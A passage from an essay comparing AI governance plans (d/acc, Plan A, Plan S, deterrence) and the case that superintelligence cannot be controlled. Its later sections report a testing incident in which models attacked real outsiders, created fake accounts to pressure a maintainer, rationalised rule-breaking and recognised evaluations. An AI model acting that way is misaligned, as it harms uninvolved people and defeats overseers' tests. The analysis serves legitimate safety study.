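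These measures address concentration of power but could make misuse worse. A rule that forced a company to share an AI able to design viruses would also spread that ability. Buterin relies on d/acc to keep a world of many powerful actors safe, so *Balance of Power* provides only half of a strategy. The measures are also slow, because a government has to pass the law, engineers have to change jobs, and competitors have to build something with what they learn. They could work against an advantage that grows over decades, but probably not against one that becomes decisive in a few months.

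### Verdon's acceleration and Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience

Guillaume Verdon thinks that fast progress will spread power without this kind of steering. He is a physicist and former Google engineer who founded Extropic and, under the name Beff Jezos, became a leading voice of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. He debated Buterin on a16z crypto's podcast *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, published on 25 March 2026. *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI’s Power Monopoly?* summarizes his view as being that broad competition diffuses power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. A company that gains a lead attracts imitators, who sell something similar for less, so customers end up with many suppliers. Slowing down to build safeguards might only let less scrupulous developers get ahead.

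The same article draws on e/acc for an effective criticism of Buterin, which is that cryptography and clever voting systems do nothing about the concentration of chips and data centres. But it also damages Verdon's case, because the chip and cloud industries became this concentrated during years of rapid progress and fierce competition. The internet is a similar precedent, since it spread access to information for a time before a few platforms came to control much of it. Buterin grants that decentralised acceleration may prevent dictatorship by one particular group, but he objects that if attack remains easier than defence, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in charge permanently. He adds that acceleration offers no good answer to AI disempowering people in general.

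Narayanan and Kapoor support a similar policy on open models, though they expect much less dramatic change from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. A hospital may take years to adopt a system that already performs well in a laboratory, because it has to test the system, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore shows how capable AI has become but doesn't refute their forecast of slow adoption. They also expect people to keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system is allowed to do.

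Advocates of spreading power favour resilience, which is a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They would put many defences outside the AI model. For example, a request to write a convincing email from a bank may come from the bank or from a criminal phishing for passwords, and the model usually cannot distinguish the two. An email provider can see that the same message is going to thousands of strangers and block it. Resilience also includes a free press, protection for whistleblowers, technical experts in government and several regulators instead of one. Some of these measures would be worthwhile whether or not superintelligence is near.

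Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on access would eventually fail, because many people know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, and would do harm in the meantime. If governments allowed only a few companies to develop powerful AI, those companies would gain economic and political influence, fewer outsiders could build defences, and much of society would depend on the same few systems. One security failure could then affect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a rogue superintelligence improbable, and they think restrictions meant to prevent it would worsen inequality and concentration of power, which they consider probable.

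That argument is strong against a licensing system that leaves a few companies in charge. It is weaker against a ban that also stops those companies, although such a ban would still need a powerful enforcer. The argument also depends heavily on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may reasonably worry more about monopolies, but at one in five, the same person would probably accept much more inequality to reduce the risk.

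### If superintelligence became feasible

General acceleration includes no way to slow development. It relies on rivals having systems of similar strength, so that nobody's superintelligence can dominate. This offers some protection from an ambitious company, provided its lead over rivals is small. It offers little protection against loss of control, because several superintelligences that all ignored their owners could fight one another or cooperate, and people would be unable to affect the outcome.

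Narayanan and Kapoor's plan would restrict how AI is used. A regulator could require human oversight in a hospital or power station and refuse to approve a system that had not proved reliable there. Such rules would give society time to adapt if AI had to pass through ordinary institutions to become powerful. They would not stop a company from building a superintelligence in its own data centre and using it for research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would give the system overwhelming power, so on their view the gap matters little. People who expect a sudden takeover would probably see it as the most important gap in the plan.

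Buterin takes the possibility more seriously. In the long term, he hopes people will stay part of any superintelligence. Developers would first build AI as tools instead of highly autonomous agents, then connect people and AI more closely through brain-computer interfaces, until the superintelligence combined both. This would take a long time, and nobody can force every developer to wait. Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay came from AI safety researchers who thought superintelligence might be about six years away. They argued that speeding up defence would not be enough on that schedule, and wanted him to say how he would also slow down the dangerous technology.

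Buterin is cautious about regulation because it often fits only current technology. SB 1047, a Californian bill, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but DeepSeek then trained its V3 model for about $6 million. Buterin therefore prefers to start with legal liability, which depends on the damage done and not on how a developer built the model. He would make users liable first. Users who could be sued for what their AI did would want tools that check with them often, which would give developers a reason to sell such tools. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that build AI or offer it as a service. More unusually, he suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. A laboratory that owned a DNA-synthesis machine would then have a strong financial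 reason to secure it beforehand. But liability could not be enforced after human extinction, and it barely restrains militaries, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would make an emergency cut of 90–99% in the world's compute. One version would put a secure component in every new industrial AI chip, but not in consumer devices. The chip would stop working unless it received three signatures each week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no industrial chip could be exempted. The cut is meant mainly to prevent loss of control. Buterin thinks that having 10 to 100 times less compute could decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast struggle against the people trying to stop it. He also thinks a year of emergency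 effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

The plan spreads the power to stop AI by letting any one of the three bodies stop it everywhere by refusing to sign. This would make it hard for a government to keep a dangerous project running, but it would also let one body extract concessions by threatening to shut down the world's AI industry. Existing chips would lack the component, and a military might secretly make chips without it. Buterin would use random inspections to catch cheats. Governments and chipmakers would also have to agree to the system before the emergency, so this part of his strategy needs much of the international cooperation that a treaty needs.

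Even a successful cut would delay progress for only a limited time. If training methods kept improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, about two years of progress would make up for a 90% cut, and a little over four years for a 99% cut. The cut would probably also slow research, so the delay could be longer. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. He regards the cut as a stopgap while people build defences, and he does not think that slowing technology down can work forever. He also thinks delay does serious harm, because technology has done so much to lengthen lives. Still, in polls he ran on social media in 2023, respondents overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay of a dangerous technology to a monopoly on it. His followers are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that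 many people who distrust concentrated power would accept a pause if it applied to everyone.

Buterin is much less willing to let a trusted group decide when to slow down. He criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for proposing that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then force limits on China. He has a similar objection to "Plan C", Alexander's fallback of racing to a lead and using it for alignment research. He argues that a good rule has to work when everyone follows it. If several companies each believe they are the responsible one, under Plan C they would all race. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) lists split model weights among his alternatives. This presumably means dividing a model's parameters among several holders so that none could run it alone.

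## Plans that combine a treaty with spread-out power

Buterin's emergency cut in compute already borrows from the treaty camp, but the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines the two strategies much more thoroughly. It recommends "Plan A", under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040 while companies in many other countries caught up with the leaders. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors wrote it as a story that runs from 2027 to 2040, because they think most AI policies prove unworkable once someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The story is a recommendation, not a forecast, and in it the American government makes good decisions and every other country pursues its own interests.

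### Plan A, stage by stage

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the story year by year. In 2029 an American president proposes a joint slowdown. China accepts, partly because it is behind and fears what the United States might do with a superintelligence. Owners of large data centres and chip factories publicly declare their main purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Developers stop all new training but keep running existing models, and engineers fit the data centres with devices that can show nobody is training new models. By the end of the year most of the world has joined, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

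The two governments would also take joint control of new chips. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that this part is easy because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. The factories would sell only to licensed customers, and the chips would go to data centres that both governments can audit. By the plan's estimate, the governments could account for about 99% of the world's AI compute. Since July the proposal has moved towards having the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American developers should slow Chinese ones too.

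Research restarts in 2030, in public. Companies must publish how they train their models, though their customers' conversations are supposed to stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives the reasons for this openness in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours. Outsiders could spot unsafe methods. They could also see what values a company was putting into its models, which would make it hard to train an AI that secretly served the chief executive. Companies couldn't keep discoveries to themselves, so rivals would catch up. Companies would also have less incentive to pay for discoveries, which should slow algorithmic progress. However, Kokotajlo's co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement.

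Publishing methods is different from publishing models, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's advice against releasing the weights of the strongest models. Terrorists could remove the safeguards and use the model to help design a biological weapon, and a covert project could use it to speed up its own research. By the plan's estimate, once such a project had AI at the level of top experts, it might need only two more months to reach superintelligence. So under Plan A a hospital could choose among many AI suppliers, but it could not run a leading model on its own machines, an option many advocates of open weights want.

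The United States and China raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same pace. In an imagined dispute in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be very valuable, but regulators approve a model by studying it before release, and one that kept learning could gain abilities nobody had tested. Chinese regulators want to allow this kind of learning, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

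The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that bargaining between the two presidents is hardly a procedure for settling disputes. Treaties usually limit how much states can settle by threats, and two countries about to make their economies vulnerable to each other would want to know the rules first. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure and that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the current race. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights. MIRI's draft treaty has clearer procedures for disputes, but its council needs consensus, so the two presidents would probably end up bargaining under that treaty too.

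Under the plan, the best AIs match top human experts in every field in 2035, and developers stop making them more capable. The AIs are kept where they could do little harm even if they were hostile, an approach safety researchers call control. They run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

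The AIs spend the pause working on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that people alone could solve it in ten years, but he thinks a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might do it in a few. If they fail, the pause can continue. In the story they succeed, and around 2040 regulators start loosening the limits. Institutions hand over more and more to AIs until people can no longer shut them all down. A careful advance to superintelligence then begins. Alexander imagines presidents still running day-to-day policy while aligned AIs control the nuclear weapons and refuse an unjustified order to launch them. The main safeguard for people has by then largely shifted from rivals checking one another to the researchers having got alignment right.

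Plan A would spread power more evenly than today, but far from equally. The United States would get 35% of the compute and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%, with most of that 45% going to nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or make chips. By 2035, each American adult would receive about $1 million a year from the proceeds of AI, while people elsewhere would receive an average of $9,000. Plan A presents these amounts, which come from its own economic model, as uncertain, and describes the gap as a concession to political reality.

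### What happens if the deal fails

The world keeps building chips during Plan A, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with far more compute than before. Plan A is therefore designed so that the new data centres wouldn't survive the deal. America builds its own in Mongolia, where China could easily attack them, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse happens in Mongolia. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". Plan A also favours progress from bigger training runs over progress from better algorithms, because governments can destroy data centres but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm.

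Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, works out what a collapse would mean if the data centres survived. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which recursive self-improvement runs away. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of $R$ since the deal, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

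$$S = 5^{\log_{10} R}.$$

In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033, which makes *S* 25, and about ten-thousandfold by 2040, which makes it roughly 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a day in 2040.

At those speeds, a few days' delay in noticing a violation could let the cheat finish, or at least smuggle its models out. Davidson worries even more that the other side would not carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence can work without an attack because each side expects retaliation, but Plan A needs someone to attack. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its own and join the race. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson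 suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but people would have to trust AI with this decision before the alignment research was finished.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, a failed Plan A could create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

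### Restricting chips and letting algorithms advance

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least to begin with. Governments would ban new chips and chip factories, and AI would improve slowly through better algorithms. A contributor to *AI 2040* from Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, favours a similar variant called "Plan A\*" and thinks that heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One *AI 2040* author ranks Plan A\* among about five plans that can compete with their own.

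The main attraction of controlling hardware is that chips and factories are physical objects, which officials find easier to police than ideas. A commenter on the announcement illustrates the difficulty of policing ideas by imagining an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the method also makes the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, and it is also dealing with complaints about biased models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. European and American companies have copied the method by the time the regulator raises the matter with India.

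The variant has drawbacks too. Better algorithms can leak to covert projects, and developers with few chips may have to use smaller models that do not reason in readable language, which makes them harder to supervise. Davidson is unsure which arrangement is safer, but he would start by restricting chips because governments could allow more data centres later but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones.

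But a freeze would probably do less to spread power. Before the deal in the scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%, and a ban on new chips would presumably leave those shares roughly unchanged. Davidson might not mind, since he sees Plan A's levelling as a risk. He thinks it would put China in a stronger position if the race restarted, and he fears that a Chinese victory would produce a global dictator.

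### Plan S and the case for a longer halt

Plan S, the shutdown that *AI 2040* offers as an alternative, resembles MIRI's treaty. Governments track most AI chips, prohibit large training runs and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models stay in use and have about twice as much compute to run on, because developers no longer need it for training. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of AI compute and every advanced chip factory. AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress is at least ten times slower.

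Larsen and his co-authors are sympathetic to a shutdown and think it might be better than Plan A. They recommend Plan A mainly because they expect even a well-run shutdown to collapse into another race within about a decade. Alignment researchers would have had only today's models to study, so they would have learned less by then than under Plan A. But Larsen and his co-authors also think inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch a shutdown, because its rules are simpler.

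The plans differ partly in timing. Plan A also begins with a pause in training, and the authors prefer a version of Plan S that would let development resume after several years of planning. They recommend Plan S to people who expect the deal to last and think more capable AIs would add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A and 25% under an all-out race. He calls these estimates rough and gives none for Plan S, so they don't help in choosing between the two plans.

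Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that capable AIs would help enough. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes him as expecting people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. He still considers Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, and hopes that attempting it would produce enough alarming evidence for leaders to switch to Plan S.

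Other critics expect alignment to take much longer than Plan A allows. One commenter on the announcement thinks humanity may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. This commenter would use a long halt to raise human intelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares have also proposed. A Plan A author replied that raising the intelligence of most of the population would take at least 40 years, and that a smaller group of enhanced people might build superintelligence sooner, since many of the people racing to build it now are already very intelligent.

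If alignment takes decades, a shutdown must last as long, and the main objection to it becomes the risk that it collapses. Another commenter proposed making collapse less dangerous by dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and the machines that print the circuits, and would disperse the engineers. If the treaty failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry, which would give them time to revive the treaty. An author conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried, however, that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little if compute were plentiful, might take the lead once the rest of the world had given up its chips. The commenter answered that chips probably wear out after about five years of use and that a covert project would struggle to replace them.

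### Deterrence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose restraining states by threat instead of by treaty, under a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from making such a bid. States would still compete in ordinary military and economic uses of AI, so several great powers would keep strong systems.

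Hendrycks and his co-authors would not spread such systems any further. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they argue that powerful states can deter one another but cannot reliably deter non-state groups. They therefore want governments to keep track of high-end chips, much as the United States has an interest in Russia keeping track of its own nuclear material. Mowshowitz describes Plan A's compute destruction as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that Plan A's members agree on inspections and on where to put the vulnerable data centres, whereas MAIM can operate without an agreement. Without one, a government relying on its spies might mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it.

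The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026, which FLI supports and Buterin praised, treats superintelligence and concentrated power as separate problems. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence under much the same conditions as FLI's earlier Statement. It also opposes AI monopolies and calls for the economic benefits to be shared widely. But it is a list of principles, so it doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how to stop the enforcer from becoming too powerful.

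### What each plan takes from the two camps

| Plan | Assumptions from supporters of a ban | Assumptions from supporters of distributed power |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Nobody can safely build superintelligence yet, and governments can verify limits on compute | Secrecy and monopoly are dangerous, and many developers of similar strength can check one another |
| Plan A with a chip freeze | Governments can control hardware, and slower progress is safer | Knowledge spreads, so restricting ideas works less well |
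| Plan S | More capable AI would add more danger than help, and a halt can last long enough to matter | Very few, though people keep access to existing models |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Others must be able to stop a dangerous project, by force if necessary | Rivals can restrain one another without a central authority |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Nobody should build superintelligence before scientists and the public accept it | A monopoly on AI is dangerous in itself |

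Plan A depends on more of these assumptions than a simple ban does, because it needs both a treaty that lasts for over a decade and expert-level AIs that many companies can use safely. In a social media post that Mowshowitz quotes, Buterin says he likes that the plan requires public research, and that any one of a few powers could trigger a worldwide cut in compute but none could exempt itself. He adds that he would be closer to Plan A's supporters if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030, and would join its critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology. He is confident of neither, so he keeps working on d/acc, which he thinks is worth doing in both cases.

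## Whether anyone could keep control of a superintelligence

Most supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would stay under human control. If they are right, any builder would lose control of it, whether a democracy, a dictatorship or a careful nonprofit. Rendall and colleagues put this in terms of international relations. A state that gained a decisive advantage from superintelligence could dominate all the others, but if the system escaped its control, the system might dominate instead.

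The same premise threatens the distributed-power strategy, because more builders would then mean more chances of failure.

### More developers, more chances of failure

Suppose that *n* developers each build a superintelligence, and that each has a probability *p* of losing control of it in a way nobody can reverse. If their failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

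The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every developer succeeds. With *p* = 0.1 and five developers, it is about 0.59, so the risk is 41%. With one developer the risk would be 10%, and with ten it would be 65%. The risk depends on the number of attempts, so one company that builds ten systems in a row, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, creates the same risk as ten companies that build one each.

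Developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. If the failures are fully correlated, either all five developers fail or none does, and the chance that at least one fails stays at 10%. The failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw makes all five fail, and each developer also has a 5.3% chance of failing independently. Each developer's total risk is still 10%, but the chance that at least one fails is about 28%.

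The number of developers matters much less when *p* is very low or very high. If *p* is 0.1%, going from one developer to five raises the risk to only 0.5%. If *p* is 90%, the first developer will probably cause a disaster anyway. MIRI's researchers are near this pessimistic end, so they would want a ban even if the world had only one AI company. At 10%, the calculation is a reason not to spread the technology, but it is a reason for a ban only if even one attempt is too dangerous. Someone who would accept one attempt could conclude that governments should license a single very careful project, which is the monopoly Buterin fears.

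Advocates of distributed power can object that the formula treats every failure as final. Rivals may catch each other's mistakes. One company's AI might notice that another's is breaking into data centres, and help to shut it down. If others stop a fraction *c* of failures in time, the risk becomes

$$P = 1-\bigl(1-p(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

With *p* = 0.1 and five developers, the risk falls from 41% to 23% if rivals stop half of the failures. Rivals would have to stop about 79% of them to make five developers as safe as one developer working alone. They might manage that if their systems were about equally strong and they could inspect one another's work, as Plan A requires. But they can help only if their own systems are still under control. If all five developers' systems have the same flaw, five developers are no more dangerous than one, but rivals offer no protection because none of them has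 a reliable AI.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but competition could change it. If five developers in a race cut corners and each one's risk rose from 10% to 15%, the total risk would be 56%. If they shared their safety methods, the total could fall below 41%. And if the first success produced a system that could stop all later failures, only the attempts before it would add to the total. That system's owner would have the kind of power the distributed-power strategy is meant to prevent.

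### The case that there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) why they expect *p* to be high. They divide AI development into the time before a system could overpower humanity and the time after. Before that point, engineers can watch a system fail, work out why and train it again. After it, a system that fails seriously will resist correction and win, so nobody can learn from the failure. The methods engineers develop on weak systems must therefore work the first time they are used on a strong one.

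Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach in flight. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones, a mistake that would have been easy to fix before launch. However, NASA could build more probes, and a probe doesn't work against its engineers.

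The argument does not depend on the AI turning hostile at some moment. A system may have behaved well only because people could always correct it, in which case engineers can infer little from its good record about what it will do once people can't correct it. It may also have options that no earlier system had, such as running a large part of the economy, so nobody will have seen how it behaves when it has them.

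Critics reply that developers improve alignment by releasing systems, finding their faults and correcting them, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work there, answered an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people may have to get a last step right the first time, but argued that they can learn about it beforehand by studying weaker systems that fail in similar ways, and by producing dangerous behaviour on purpose in a laboratory to see what removes it. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, researchers never have to rely on methods they have tested only on much weaker systems.

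How convincing this reply is depends on how many faults show up early. Suppose a fraction *h* of a system's dangerous faults stays hidden until the system could overpower people, and each round of release and correction removes a fraction *r* of the visible faults that remain. After *k* rounds, the fraction left is

$$F_k = h + (1-h)(1-r)^k.$$

If each round of correction removes half of the faults that researchers can detect, and no faults are hidden, ten rounds leave 0.1% of them. If a tenth of the faults are hidden, ten rounds leave 10.1%, and a hundred rounds still leave 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why steady improvement from one model to the next doesn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares think many faults are hidden. Supporters of repeated correction think few are, or that researchers will learn to find them by looking inside the models. Rapid progress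 would also leave time for fewer rounds.

### The July incident and its replays

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally produced some evidence on this during a hacking exercise. The models had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. They had left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do.

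In ten runs, a model took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The tenth was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, but it said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

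The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to complete by legitimate means, though Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, as UK AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported UK AISI's attempt to find out why it happened. The researchers replayed the worst case in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from that summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information to its summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and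 let it continue. In separate copies of the simulation, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they answered, if asked, that an attack would do harm.

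Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed favoured letting the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. Such reasoning is a problem for oversight because a monitor that reads it may accept the invalid justifications.

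They also ran a much larger test to see whether the incident was a fluke. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Company | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
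| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, since every scenario was a hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had already failed. The replays are more informative about alignment in general. They show that a model can answer a moral question correctly and then act against its answer, so developers cannot rely on good answers as evidence of good behaviour. There is no obvious reason why this gap would close by itself in a superintelligence. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications than less capable Anthropic models, so greater capability may not even bring a better understanding of what users want.

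The incident is weak evidence for the rest of the ban camp's argument. Mythos 5 was trying to finish an assignment, not break out of its test environment, and the investigation found no sign that it had lasting goals of its own or wanted power. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step towards catastrophe, and the July incident, in which the safeguards held, is evidence only of the first step, an initial failure.

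The reasons some models did not go through with an attack may be the most worrying detail for stronger systems. In the models' written reasoning, the stated reasons were mostly harm or the limits of the task for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but mostly practical obstacles for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than good alignment, and a superintelligence would face far fewer obstacles.

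### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

Repeated correction seems to have worked on Anthropic's later models. The rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, also did better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what software can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

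These results show that developers can make a specific kind of bad behaviour much rarer in tests within months, but not that it has become rare everywhere. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs in the large test, while more recent Anthropic models considered it much more often. In the replays, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. The improvement could therefore come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both, and UK AISI's researchers say they cannot tell. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the explanation.

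Test awareness in AI models is still increasing. Anthropic audits its models with tools that read some of what happens inside them, and scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for test awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. UK AISI ran a different test on a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

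cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. Without one, it is hard to know how much to discount a figure like 3.1%. Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting from its tools were fabricated. A model that thinks its victims are imaginary may attack more freely than it would attack real people, so Astra's 32% could be an overestimate.

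A superintelligence would presumably recognise nearly every test that people could design. Passing them all would therefore show only that it knew how its developers wanted it to behave, though failing would still be a good reason to stop. UK AISI described alignment tests as much harder science than capability tests, because they have to establish what a model will do when it has the chance, not just what it can do. Tools that read a model's internal states may avoid this problem, since they don't depend on what the model writes, but nobody has shown that they would work on a system far more capable than its examiners.

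Repeated correction also requires people to find the failures. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff discovered in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, which found no more cases as severe. Anthropic could still act on the fourth incident after about seven months, but that delay would be far too long with a system capable of irreversible harm.

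### What Anthropic concludes from its own tests

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on the repeated-correction argument. Anthropic's experience with earlier models is one of its reasons for thinking that it hasn't missed any severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. It rates such misalignment as very unlikely, but if the misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and test awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes. Yudkowsky and Soares give similar reasons for distrusting the record of earlier models.

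After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, according to its *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Mythos 5.1. It kept the rating at low for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees, although he thinks such ratings are ultimately based on "vibes".

A low rating for Mythos 5.2 is weak evidence about superintelligence. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research, let alone outperform people at everything else. Every system tested so far falls on the side of Yudkowsky and Soares's dividing line where failures are survivable, so both they and their critics would have predicted no catastrophe yet. The tests are more useful for judging Plan A, which would hand alignment research to expert-level AIs. A model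 whose reasoning leads it to justify breaking rules to finish a task would be a poor choice for that research, and the fall in such behaviour since July is moderately good news if it is real.

### An experiment in resolving the disagreement

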